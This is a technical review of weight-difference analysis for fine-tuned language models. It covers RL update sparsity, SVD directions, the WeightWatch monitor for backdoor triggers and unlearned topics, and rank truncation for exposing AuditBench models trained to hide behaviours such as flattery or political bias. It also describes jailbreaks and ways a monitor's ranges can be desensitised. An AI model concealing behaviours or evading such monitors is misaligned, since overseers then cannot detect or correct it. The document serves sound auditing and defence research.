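Five RL runs from one base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, changed many of the same parameters despite using different data and, in some cases, different algorithms. Zhu and colleagues measured the Jaccard overlap between runs, which is the number of parameters changed in both runs divided by the number changed in at least one. In block 13, the average overlap was 0.58 for the query matrix, compared with 0.43 expected by chance, and the other six matrices gave similar results. If two runs change the same number of parameters, an overlap of 0.58 means they share about 73% of their changed parameters, and 0.43 means they share about 60%.

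The changes form stripes along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the output projection. The stripes had appeared by 240 updates and were still present at 1,200. Earlier, Mukherjee and colleagues had found that two DPO runs with different random seeds shared 60.5% of their changed parameters, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When they compared a DPO model with a PRIME model trained on other data, the shared parameters made up 59.1% of one model's changes and 33.2% of the other's, compared with 23.0% and 12.9% expected by chance.

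Both chance levels assume that every weight in a matrix is equally likely to change, which bfloat16 rules out. In a hypothetical matrix, half the weights are small and change in 90% of runs, while the other half are large and change in 30%. Each run changes 60% of the weights on average. Two independent runs would have 45% of the weights change in both and 75% change in at least one, for a Jaccard overlap of 0.60. The usual formula would give a chance level of 0.43. Differences in weight size could therefore produce an overlap like the observed one, even if the two runs had nothing else in common. A better baseline would compare weights of similar size. The stripes suggest that the size of individual weights isn't the only factor, although whole rows and columns can also differ in typical size.

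To test for a causal link, Zhu and colleagues altered two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In layer 25 they rotated the value and output matrices so that the rotations cancel, and in layer 20 they also reordered the attention heads. After RL, the parameters that changed in these two layers overlapped with those changed in an unaltered run only at chance level, while the overlap stayed high in the other layers. Zhu and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the updates.

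The result shows that the pattern depends on how the base model is stored, but it can't distinguish the theory from simpler explanations. Reordering the heads moves each weight to a new position, so a position-by-position comparison would fail even if training changed exactly the same weights. A rotation mixes each weight with others and changes its size, which affects how easily rounding hides an update to it.

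The evidence that RL avoids "principal weights", the entries that are largest in a low-rank approximation of the base matrix, is similarly ambiguous. RL changed fewer of these weights than expected by chance, and more of the weights close to zero. When Zhu and colleagues excluded principal weights that were themselves small, the overlap with the changed weights fell further. Rounding alone would produce both results, because larger weights need larger updates before their stored values change.

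Training experiments offer somewhat better evidence. Zhu and colleagues trained only selected parameters of the 1.5-billion-parameter model for 500 steps and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests. The model scored 58.6 with full training, 55.4 when they trained only the principal half of the weights, and 56.9 when they trained only the other half. Training the non-principal and small weights together, about 74% of the parameters, gave 58.4, while training a random selection of the same size gave 56.9. The order fits the theory, but the gaps are small. Even with only the principal half trained, which the theory predicts should do worst, the model scored only about three points below full training. Rounding may contribute here too, because the model generates text with its bfloat16 copy, in which updates to large weights take longer to appear.

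They also compared LoRA with PiSSA, which starts its adapter from the strongest directions of the base matrix. In RL, PiSSA did no better than LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. This could be because changes along the strong directions are harmful, but PiSSA's factors also start out large, so the same learning rate can produce a larger change in the product BA.

### What float32 shows

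If rounding produces the sparsity, larger updates or a more precise number format should remove it. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate and found that the sparsity largely disappeared, though they give no figures. They also cite a 2025 study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which storing the weights in float32 removed most of the sparsity without improving task performance.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured weight changes directly in *SparseRL-Sync*, an engineering project to reduce the data sent from the machines that train a model to those that generate its responses. They recorded the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B before and after each transfer in five RL set-ups. Only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bfloat16 values changed from one transfer to the next, while more than 99.4% of the float32 values did. In one of these runs, they also found that 2.4% of the values changed in float16, which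 has ten binary digits after the leading one, and 0.07% changed in an 8-bit format. These percentages are per transfer, so they are not comparable with the 36% to 92% of parameters that remain unchanged over a whole run.

The same stored values tended to change repeatedly. By the tenth transfer, 72% to 77% of the values that changed had already changed in an earlier transfer, although the earlier transfers together can have changed at most about 6% of the model. This may be partly because a weight can flip back and forth between two bfloat16 values when its float32 copy lies near their midpoint.

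These figures settle one disagreement in favour of Zhu and colleagues. Mukherjee and colleagues had concluded from saved checkpoints of a PRIME run that about 72% of the parameters were never updated and that another 8% received updates that cancelled out. The float32 copies show that training changes almost every parameter at almost every step. These changes may not all matter, because Adam scales weak gradients up to a similar step size as strong ones, so a float32 change may reflect a very weak reward signal. The published model also runs only on the stored bfloat16 values, so the parameters that are unchanged in bfloat16 are unchanged for its users.

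### The role of KL

The two groups seem to contradict each other about KL. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with and without a KL penalty. The share of parameters that stayed unchanged was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it, so they conclude that KL regularisation matters little. Zhu and colleagues, however, name a KL constraint as the first of the three causes in their theory.

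The contradiction is mostly one of wording. The experiment removed the explicit penalty, while the theory refers to a limit that remains without it. Zhu and colleagues mainly used DAPO, an algorithm with no penalty, and in one such run the divergence from the starting model still rose only gradually. But if clipping and small steps count as a KL constraint, removing the penalty cannot test the theory, so it has to be tested through some other prediction. Their proof also assumes that clipping keeps the probability ratios within the set range. In practice, clipping only removes the incentive to push a token's ratio further once it is outside that range.

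Both explanations hold that a model training on its own outputs needs only small changes to its probabilities. Neither group ran the most direct test, which would be to train the same checkpoint separately with SFT on other people's text and with RL, using the same optimiser, learning rate and number of updates. Different learning rates may therefore explain part of the difference between SFT and RL.

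### Distillation on the model's own outputs

On-policy distillation, a method between SFT and RL, helps to separate these causes. A smaller student model generates the responses, and a larger teacher model scores every token in them. The data come from the student, as in RL, but the feedback is as detailed as in SFT. In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in all three ways and repeated the measurements of Zhu and colleagues. They started the distillation and RL runs from the SFT-trained model.

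| Measure | SFT | On-policy distillation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters unchanged | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Rotation of the top directions in one typical layer | above 10° | about 1° | below 0.5° |
| Relative change in singular values | about 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Share of changes in the smallest 30% of weights | 32% | 54% | 73% |

This replicates the earlier contrast on newly trained models. For three RL models that both groups measured, the percentages of unchanged parameters also agree to within one point. The SFT column is hard to interpret because SFT had a peak learning rate ten times that of the other two methods. Comparing distillation with RL is fairer, since both used the same starting point, learning rate (0.000001) and mathematics problems, and neither had a KL penalty. Distillation changed about twice as many parameters in 299 training steps as RL did in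 1,023, so training on the model's own outputs cannot be the only thing that determines sparsity. The detail of the feedback also seems to matter, probably because token-by-token scores push the weights more consistently than a single reward for a whole response.

The first three rows of the table largely reflect the size of the update. A smaller ΔW turns the top directions less and changes the singular values less, whatever its direction. To test whether RL updates tend toward particular directions, one would have to scale the updates to the same size first, or measure their alignment in a way that doesn't depend on size.

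### How a full-rank update can be concentrated

Mukherjee and colleagues report that RL updates have 99% of the maximum rank, but this does not rule out a simple description of them, because rounding alone can give an RL update full numerical rank, as it can a merged low-rank adapter. Suppose a rank-one update has rows (3, 2) and (1.5, 1), in arbitrary units, and the weight in the last position is so large that a change of 1 rounds to zero. The stored update has rows (3, 2) and (1.5, 0). Its rank is two, the maximum, yet its first singular direction still has 96% of the energy. In a large matrix, rounding deletes entries in a scattered pattern, which usually raises the rank of even a very simple update to nearly full.

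In *GeoRA*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) plotted the singular values of the difference between a fully RL-trained model and its base, and found a few large values followed by a long tail. As a control, they took random noise and set most of its entries to zero. Its spectrum stayed about as flat as that of dense noise, so the concentration in the RL update is not a by-product of sparsity. They give only plots, without summary numbers, so readers can't tell how many directions would capture, say, 90% of the energy.

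The GeoRA study proposes a training method that starts a rank-16 adapter from directions found among the small and non-principal weights of the base model. On Qwen3-8B, this method scored 78.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 78.4% for full RL and 75.6% for ordinary LoRA. This result supports the view that a low-rank update can be enough. So do earlier experiments in *LoRA Without Regret*, by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), where even rank-one adapters matched full RL. The GeoRA study also reports a size-independent measure of alignment with the base model's singular directions. Ordinary LoRA adapters trained with RL were equally aligned with the strongest and the weakest directions (0.15 for both in Llama and 0.18 for both in Qwen). If RL always steered updates away from the strong directions, one would expect lower alignment with the strongest. The study doesn't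 report this measure for full RL, which may still steer updates away from the strong directions.

Shen and colleagues found that the stable rank rose during SFT, fell during RL and stayed within a narrow range during distillation. Distillation and RL ended with similar stable ranks even though the distillation update was considerably larger, so a low stable rank doesn't just reflect a small update.

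They also tested whether a few directions are enough for the rest of training. About a fifth of the way through, they computed the SVD of the update so far and took its top 16 input directions, the columns of a matrix V. From then on they replaced each gradient g with gVVᵀ, so later updates could change only how the weights act on those directions. Distillation performed as well as before, but SFT did worse. The model kept what it had learned in the first fifth of training, which may explain some of distillation's success. The experiment did not include RL, and 16 random directions would have been a useful control.

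### Reading a map of changed parameters

A map of changed parameters reveals frozen tensors and gives a rough idea of how the developer trained the model. A weight difference with 80% zeros suggests RL or another method with small updates, and one with 5% suggests ordinary SFT. Neither inference is safe without knowing the learning rate and the storage format. SFT on a model's own answers can leave over 90% of the parameters unchanged, and one RL model measured by Zhu and colleagues had only 36% unchanged.

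The positions of the changes depend largely on the base model. In the five runs that Zhu and colleagues compared, training on mathematics, on code or on a mixture of tasks changed weights in much the same positions. Many changes in one attention head of a suspect model may therefore have nothing to do with the behaviour under investigation, because a harmless RL run from the same base might well change that head too. A comparison with such a run should match weights by size. None of the experiments in these studies used the positions alone to identify what a model had learned.

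The values of the changes contain more information, since a behaviour may depend on how thousands of small entries combine into one direction. But rounding to bfloat16 distorts the values too. Near a weight of 0.02, a true change of 0.00005 is stored as zero and one of 0.00007 as 0.00012, while the same changes to a weight of 0.001 are stored almost exactly. The stored difference therefore gives too much influence to coordinates with small base weights. This matters most for RL, where typical changes are close to the rounding threshold. The float32 weights from training, where available, are better for studying what the training did, and the bfloat16 weights are better for studying the model that people run.

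## Reading the main directions of a difference

Each term of the SVD, σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, pairs an input direction vᵢ with an output direction uᵢ. The two need separate labels because vᵢ indicates what the change responds to and uᵢ indicates what it adds to the output.

Gradient descent gives some reason to expect these directions to reflect the training data. In plain gradient descent, one token changes W by −ηgxᵀ, where η is the learning rate, x is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. ΔW is the sum of these changes over all tokens and steps, so its input directions are mixtures of the training inputs x and its output directions are mixtures of the gradients g. Zhong and Raghunathan work out the extreme case in which every step uses the same x. The sum is then (−ηΣg)xᵀ, a rank-one matrix whose input direction is x scaled to length one.

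Real training uses many different inputs, and Adam rescales the entries, so the correspondence is looser. A phrase that recurs in hundreds of examples still contributes nearly the same x each time, so it should stand out. Anything else that recurs should stand out too, such as the marker that opens every assistant turn, so a strong direction may reflect only a repeated marker.

### An early case: safety fine-tuning

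Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied which inputs the weight difference from safety training responds to. Their main experiments use an artificial language and a small transformer with six blocks. Each request combines a task with something to perform it on, and whether the request is safe depends only on the combination of the two. In English terms, designing a bicycle and recounting the history of bombs are both safe, but designing a bomb is not. Safety training taught the model to carry out safe requests and answer unsafe ones with a single null token.

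They computed ΔW for the first MLP matrix of a block, which reads from the residual stream. They took the matrix's input a at the position where the model is about to answer, scaled it to length one, and calculated σᵢ(vᵢ·a) for the top 15 directions. This is the amount of uᵢ that the change adds to the matrix's output. In the last block, this amount was close to zero for safe requests and clearly larger for unsafe ones. The difference was greater after DPO than after SFT, and greater at higher learning rates.

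The output directions of the change lay largely outside the space spanned by the main output directions of the base matrix, counting enough of these to hold 99% of its energy. This was much more pronounced than in a control model that had received ordinary instruction tuning. The change therefore wrote to directions that the base matrix hardly writes to by itself.

Successful jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around the safety training, activated these directions about as little as safe requests did. This is partly expected, because Jain and colleagues analysed only the attacks that worked, and a prompt that strongly activated the refusal change would probably have failed. The result still helps to locate the failure, since these prompts barely activated the change in the layers examined, so no later layer had to override it.

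They repeated parts of the analysis on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. For both, they compared the pretrained model with the chat model, so the difference includes all the instruction tuning as well as the safety training.

### Labelling a direction

Jain and colleagues knew in advance which inputs mattered, but an analyst with an unfamiliar fine-tuned model has only the directions and needs a way to describe them in words.

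The easiest way to describe an output direction u in words is to use the model's vocabulary. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's vector. The analyst can apply the same step to u, including the fixed scaling in the final normalisation, and list the highest-scoring tokens. These are the tokens that adding u to the final stream would promote most.

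Only directions in the residual stream can be translated into tokens this way. The attention output projection and the MLP down-projection write to the stream, so this works for their output directions. Their input directions are patterns over attention-head outputs or MLP neurons, which can't be matched to token vectors. The five matrices that read from the stream have input directions that can be compared with the model's input token embeddings.

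Token lists are most reliable in the first and last few blocks of the network. In the last few, little processing remains between u and the token scores. In the first few, the stream still resembles the original token vectors, which helps with interpreting input directions. A direction in the middle may affect the output only through what later layers compute from it. Its nearest tokens can then be meaningless, since even a random direction has nearest tokens.

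Another way is to run the model on a large collection of text, measure how strongly the activation at each token aligns with the direction, and read the texts with the highest and lowest values. This works at any depth, and also for input directions outside the residual stream if one records the activations that enter the matrix. Texts that align with v activate the change, while alignment with u means that the stream contains what the change writes, which the base model's own weights may have put there. The label also depends on the collection, since a direction for Latin poetry will be labeled as something else if the collection contains no Latin.

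An analyst who already has a set of concept vectors can match a direction to named concepts. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Weights to Concepts* for CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, so its text encoder can produce a vector for any phrase. They found that picking the phrase closest to the direction often misleads. If a direction stands for a red apple and the list of concepts has only "red" and "apple", the closest match gives only half the meaning.

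Their alternative describes a direction as a weighted sum of a few concepts. It builds the sum one concept at a time, and at each step chooses the concept γ with the highest value of

r·γ + λ × (average similarity of γ to the concepts already chosen),

where r is the part of the direction not yet explained. It then refits all the weights, which may not be negative, and updates r. With λ = 0 this is a standard method that reconstructs the direction well but tends to produce a jumble of unrelated concepts. A positive λ favours concepts that belong together. One direction in the original CLIP model came out as "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", with weights between 0.16 and 0.21. The nearest concept alone would have suggested girls, while the five together indicate the number two.

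No setting reconstructed every direction perfectly, even with 50 concepts. Still, when Gentile and colleagues replaced the directions in CLIP's last layer with their reconstructions, the model's image classification accuracy hardly fell, so the concepts captured most of what matters for those tasks.

They then applied the method to weight differences. They fine-tuned CLIP to classify flowers, pets and birds, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. For each attention head in the last four layers, they multiplied the value and output matrices together and subtracted the product before fine-tuning from the product after it. Using the product avoids the problem of cancelling rotations. A language model then judged whether each direction's concepts were relevant to the training subject. Most were relevant for all three subjects and every training method. The flower model's top directions gave "alpine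 flowers" and "camelia flower", the pet model's "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau", and the bird model's "black catbird" and "chiffchaff".

This is good evidence that the main directions of a difference can reflect what the developer trained the model on. The percentages would be easier to interpret with a control, such as the share of the pet model's directions that the same judge considers relevant to flowers. CLIP is also an unusually favourable case because its text encoder was trained to match its image vectors. The nearest equivalent for a language model is probably the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder.

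### Monitoring with WeightWatch

Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses the directions without labelling them. For each block, it takes the SVD of the weight differences in the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection, and keeps the top 20 output directions from each, for a total of 40 per block. It then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. After each block, it computes the cosine similarity between the residual stream at every token and each of that block's directions, and records the lowest and highest values so far.

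The program flags a new conversation if any token's value for any direction falls more than 0.01 outside the range recorded for that direction. It then widens the range to include the new value. The full implementation keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the assistant's, and it ignores the last three blocks for numerical stability.

Since the range has two ends, it doesn't matter whether the SVD returned u or −u. The similarity measures how much of u is in the stream, regardless of what put it there. A flag therefore means that the stream contains an unusual amount of something fine-tuning altered, but it doesn't show that ΔW wrote it on this occasion.

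Zhong and Raghunathan examined a model from a competition on poisoned RLHF (reinforcement learning from human ratings, some of them falsified). The model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. They took 313 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 write a harmless counterpart to each. One direction from the attention output difference in layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. This direction ranked only twelfth in its matrix by singular value, so an analyst who looked at just the top few would have missed it.

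The main test covers three kinds of backdoored models: LoRA adapters, models trained with PPO on poisoned ratings, and full fine-tunes. The first two kinds were already public, and Zhong and Raghunathan trained the full fine-tunes. The "prompts" column counts triggered prompts that the monitor flagged before the model began its answer, and the "completions" column counts those flagged by the end of the answer. The last two columns give false positives on held-out conversations and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

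| Training | Trigger | Prompts | Completions | False positives, conversations | False positives, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One phrase | 100% | 100% | 0.36% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | Two phrases together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% | 0.20% |
| LoRA | Several phrases | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | Sleeper-agent phrase | 100% | 100% | 0.42% | 0.39% |
| LoRA | Virtual prompt injection | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
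| Full | One phrase | 100% | 100% | 0.56% | 0.12% |
| Full | Two phrases together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% | 0.10% |
| Full | Several phrases | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% | 0.07% |
| PPO | One phrase | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

The monitor did poorly on the LoRA adapter with several trigger phrases. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this is because two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the conversations used to set the monitor's ranges. That explanation looks doubtful, because the sleeper-agent trigger also involves "2024" and the monitor caught it every time. When they trained a replacement adapter with three invented words such as BADMAGIC, detection before the answer rose from 27.3% to 52.5%, but detection by the end rose only from 66.7% to 69.7%. The percentages fit a test set of 99 prompts, which would make the second gain three prompts. A rate of about two thirds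 would also result if the monitor caught two of the three phrases and missed the other, perhaps because each phrase appears in fewer examples and leaves a weaker direction.

An earlier version of the paper reported lower figures for full fine-tuning. The monitor flagged 99% of completions for one phrase, 73% for several phrases and 56% for two phrases together, with false positives around 1%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower figures to the training data, a small public set of uneven quality that left the models incoherent. They generated new data and retrained the models, and the 56% rose to 100%. The improvement came from better models rather than a better method, so the older figures are still evidence of how the method performs on a badly trained backdoor. However, an attacker who wanted people to use the model would have good reason to avoid incoherence.

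Each row for full fine-tuning averages 15 checkpoints, from three training runs saved at five points each. The backdoors started to work around step 250, after the checkpoints at steps 100 and 200. The monitor caught every triggered prompt in these early checkpoints too, for both the one-phrase and the two-phrase triggers. It must therefore detect that training has made the phrase special to the model, whether or not the phrase activates the backdoor yet. This fits Petrowitsch and colleagues' finding that the weights of harmless control models also pointed to the phrase, so a flag is a reason to inspect a prompt but not evidence of harmful intent.

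To test whether subtracting the base model matters, Zhong and Raghunathan also took directions from the fine-tuned weights themselves. In two of the five PPO models, these directions still caught every triggered prompt, so a high detection rate doesn't by itself show that the directions of ΔW are special. In the other three, they caught 7%, 43% and 45% of completions, with about 10% false positives. Subtraction is therefore essential for some models. The full method also caught more triggers in all five models than a baseline that used the size of activation differences.

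The monitor can also detect topics that a developer tried to remove from a model through unlearning. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, it flagged 91.0% of completions on the subject. It flagged 95.4% of harmful requests to a model trained with a method called circuit breakers, but only 36.2% of questions on hazardous biology and computer security put to Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget both. The false positive rate was at most 1.8%. Zhong and Raghunathan had filtered the removed material out of the conversations used to set the ranges. In real use, those conversations would include some of it, which would widen the ranges. Someone who has the directions can also use them to undo protective training.

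### How many false alarms to expect

The range method limits the chance of a false alarm without assuming anything about the shape of the data. If n conversations are in random order, each is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, so the last one has the highest value with probability 1/n. It has the lowest value with the same probability. The chance that it falls outside the range set by the n − 1 conversations before it is therefore 2/n. With t directions, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 2t/n.

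A model with 32 blocks and 40 directions in each has t = 1,280. The bound is then 2,560/n, so reaching 1% takes 256,000 conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 and held out a tenth to measure false positives, which leaves 45,000 to set the ranges and gives a bound of 5.7%. Their implementation skips three blocks, which reduces t to 1,160, but it also uses separate ranges for user and assistant tokens, which doubles the number of chances for an alarm and raises the bound to about 10%.

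The observed rates on the held-out conversations, 0.20% to 0.70%, are far lower than the bound. The bound adds up the risks as if no two directions ever flagged the same conversation. A text in a rare language or full of strange symbols probably sets records in many directions at once, but it counts as only one false positive. The tolerance of 0.01 also prevents many false positives from values that barely set a record.

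The guarantee strictly covers only traffic similar to that used to set the ranges. The method appears to tolerate some departure from it, since the MMLU rates were all below 0.4%, and the 15 one-phrase checkpoints had false positive rates between 0.1% and 0.7% on 1,000 prompts from a third collection.

As the false positive rate falls, the monitor can also miss more, because ranges only ever widen. One very odd conversation early on makes the monitor less sensitive in that direction from then on. Similarly, once the monitor has flagged a triggered prompt and widened the range, it may miss the next prompt with that trigger. The detection rates in the table are for triggers the monitor hasn't seen before, so an operator would have to act on the first flag or stop flagged conversations from updating the ranges.

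### Auditing three instruction-tuned models

If the extreme values mark unusual conversations, reading those conversations should show what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan first tried this on models whose training they knew. Among the extreme transcripts for the model trained to forget Harry Potter, 94 mentioned him by name, compared with between one and four for each of five other models. This difference is clear, but those 94 were only 1.8% of the model's extreme transcripts, so most of them concerned something else even though the model was fine-tuned on a single subject.

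They then used a million conversations to audit the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 read the ten transcripts with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest, and summarised them in labels of at most ten words. One label was "Chinese Midjourney image-prompt snippets ending on concrete visual characters" (Midjourney is an image generator). They then counted keywords in the roughly 1,000 to 1,200 labels for each model.

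| Word in the label | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| "multilingual" | 49.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |
| "refusal" | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| "math" or "formula" | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| "step" | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| "emoji" | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| words beginning "politi" | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| "Midjourney" | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Text in less common languages probably produces unusual activations in almost any direction, so the "multilingual" label on half of OLMo's directions likely reflects the unusual text in the collection as much as what instruction tuning changed. The Midjourney labels may have a similar origin, since they appear in all three models and a collection of user chats with many requests for image prompts would produce them. The comparison between models also depends on the counting method. Qwen has the most directions labeled Midjourney, but in an analysis that counted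 mentions in the transcripts, OLMo came first with 83, ahead of Qwen with 47 and Llama with 27.

Some of the differences between models showed up in their behaviour. Given 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This supports the finding of 26 emoji directions in Qwen, but not finer distinctions, because OLMo used emojis far more often than Llama despite having one emoji direction where Llama had two. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the word "first" appeared in 77% of Qwen's answers, 70% of Llama's and 30% of OLMo's, which Zhong and Raghunathan take as a sign of step-by-step reasoning. The measure is rough, but it places OLMo last, as do the counts for "step".

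OLMo's training data are public, which allows a more direct check. Zhong and Raghunathan sampled 3,000 examples from its SFT and DPO data and had a language model classify them by subject. Emojis were rare both in the data (0.13% for SFT and 0.07% for DPO) and among the labels. Midjourney prompts and Chinese ideological content each made up 0.10% of the SFT data and 0.13% of the DPO data, but three directions were labeled as Midjourney prompts and none as Chinese ideological content. At these rates, a sample of 3,000 contains three or four examples of each, too few to support a conclusion either way.

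The labels matched the data less well for the larger subjects. Political content accounted for 1.7% to 3.7% of the data but none of the labels, and mathematics accounted for 4.8% to 7.7% of the data but only 1.5% of the labels. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that data on a subject need not change behaviour, and point out that OLMo solves only 8.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80.6% for a Llama model. They may well be right, but if matches between data and labels count in favour of the method and mismatches show only that training had little effect, no result can count against it. Zhong and Raghunathan recommend testing behaviour instead, which gives better evidence.

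The audit can find only what occurs in the conversations, so it will miss a backdoor unless someone happens to have typed the trigger. This limitation comes from labelling directions by their extreme texts, since the SVD of the weight difference needs no data.

### Common errors

An audit of this kind yields some 20 texts for each of a thousand directions. Among 20,000 texts, a few will be striking regardless of what the fine-tune did, so a single vivid example is poor evidence for a label. A better test is to write the label from half of a direction's extreme texts, mix the other half with ordinary texts, and see whether someone who knows only the label can pick out the extreme ones. Repeating the test with random directions, and with directions from a harmless fine-tune of the same base, shows how often a convincing label appears by chance. Even if a label passes, it describes only what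 accompanies the direction and doesn't show that the direction causes the behaviour.

Ignoring the arbitrary sign can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the tokens closest to u are "sorry" and "cannot", and those closest to −u are "sure" and "certainly". The term adds σ(v·x)u to the output, so if v·x is negative for harmful requests, the change pushes the model towards compliance, even though the tokens closest to u suggest stronger refusals. The remedy is to run relevant text through the model and flip u and v together if v·x is mostly negative. The sign also matters when only one end of a direction is labelled. The concept sums that Gentile and colleagues use allow only positive weights, so v and −v receive different concepts, and the SVD doesn't determine which of them to label. Merging both ends into one summary, as in the audit of the three models, can also hide that they have nothing in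 common.

Directions with nearly equal singular values should not have separate labels, because they are arbitrary within the plane they span. If one behaviour concerns French and another concerns contracts, with equal strength, the SVD may return their sum and their difference. The difference has French texts at one end and contracts at the other, so an analyst might infer an opposition between French and law that the model does not contain.

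Singular values that are close but not equal cause the same problem when there is any noise. With singular values of 1.00 and 0.98, a disturbance of size 0.01 from rounding or a different random seed can turn both directions by about 22 degrees. With values of 1.00 and 0.50, the same disturbance turns them by about one degree. It helps to print the singular values next to the labels and to treat neighboring directions with similar values as a group. For two directions u₁ and u₂, √((u₁·x)² + (u₂·x)²) is the length of an activation x's projection onto their plane. This length stays the same when the directions rotate within the plane or change sign, so one can rank texts by it and give the pair a single label.

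## Testing directions by removing or isolating them

An analyst has to change the model to find out whether a direction produces a behaviour, and see whether the behaviour changes too. This holds even if the direction has a convincing label or set off an alarm in Zhong and Raghunathan's WeightWatch.

### Three interventions

Let W be a base matrix and σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ the terms of its ΔW. Deleting term i from the fine-tuned matrix gives

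W + ΔW − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ.

Keeping only the top k terms gives

W + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ.

Projection leaves the weights alone. While the model runs, the analyst takes the residual stream h and removes its component along a direction u of length one:

h → h − (u·h)u.

Projecting a direction u out of the activations removes more than deleting the fine-tuned term that writes u. Suppose the base model's weights add 5 units of u to the residual stream at some token and the fine-tuned term adds 2. Deleting the term leaves 5 units, while projecting u out leaves none. If the base model already used u to refuse harmful requests, projection removes those refusals too. A behaviour that disappears under projection therefore depends on u, but fine-tuning may not be the source of u. This limitation applies to work on emergent misalignment in which researchers projected a misalignment direction out of the activations.

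Deleting a term from one weight matrix can leave behind an effect that projecting its output direction u out of the residual stream would remove. Many matrices write to the stream, and if fine-tuning has made twenty of them write u, deleting the term from one leaves the other nineteen unchanged.

Deleting a term from the weight difference tests whether the fine-tuned behaviour depends on it, and adding only that term to the base model tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. The two results can differ. If either of two terms can produce the behaviour alone, deleting just one leaves the behaviour intact. If the behaviour requires both terms, deleting either one removes it, even though neither can produce it alone.

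### Rank truncation on AuditBench

SVD rank truncation keeps only the first term of each weight difference's SVD. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents it as a way to expose behaviours that a model has learned to conceal. The test models come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 model organisms covering 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to notice, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in particular situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

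Each behaviour has four versions, which combine two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model to hide it. Half the models learned from 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which showed the behaviour. The other models learned from 40,000 synthetic documents describing how a fictional model called PRISM-4 behaves, and a system prompt then identifies them as PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues taught concealment by collecting conversations in which the model confessed and rewriting its answers to remove the confession. They trained on the rewritten answers with either SFT or KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

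Work on rank truncation began with the adapter of one document-trained model, a version of Qwen 3 14B that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Most of its matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the first direction held at least half of the energy. The guess was that this direction contained the behaviour and the weaker ones contained the concealment. If so, cutting each matrix to rank one would keep the behaviour and remove the concealment.

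They truncated all 56 adapters and used 15 different prompts to get each model to disclose any unusual traits. GPT-5 made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour from the 15 answers, and another language model judged whether any guess was right. Over nine repetitions, the average success rate was 85% to 98% for models trained on documents and 18% to 38% for those trained on transcripts. In one example, the answers from the model with the full adapter mentioned only hedging too much. After truncation, they mentioned that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations, which is close to the actual hidden behaviour.

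"Rank one" here means one direction per matrix. A model with 168 adapted matrices keeps 168 directions after truncation, so even if it fully retains a behaviour, that doesn't show that the behaviour lies along a single direction.

The success rates look good beside those of Sheshadri and colleagues' own tools. In their best tool, a second model writes many openings of texts for the suspect model to continue. With it, their investigator found the right behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT concealment and 82.6% with KTO. But that investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, rather than GPT-5, and their main figures are for Llama 3.3 70B, whereas the published truncation example is a Qwen model. The most useful comparison would be with GPT-5's success rate when it reads the untruncated models' answers to the same 15 prompts. That figure is missing, so one can't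 tell how much truncation contributed.

### Does the first term hold the behaviour?

The researchers say they have not verified their explanation, and they know of no strong theoretical reason why training should put different behaviours into separate singular terms. AuditBench is a good place to look for this separation because Sheshadri and colleagues froze the behaviour adapter, trained a second adapter for concealment, and then added the two. This gives ΔW = M + N, where M is the behaviour adapter's product and N is the concealment adapter's product.

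The SVD of the sum need not return M and N separately. If their input directions are perpendicular and their output directions are too, each singular term belongs to one adapter or the other. But both adapters may respond to the same input, for example the system prompt that mentions PRISM-4. Take M = 3b₁aᵀ and N = b₂aᵀ. Then

M + N = (3b₁ + b₂)aᵀ,

which already has rank one. Truncation would remove nothing, and the first term would contain the behaviour and the concealment together.

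Anyone who has the two adapters can check this directly, because

σ₁ = u₁ᵀMv₁ + u₁ᵀNv₁.

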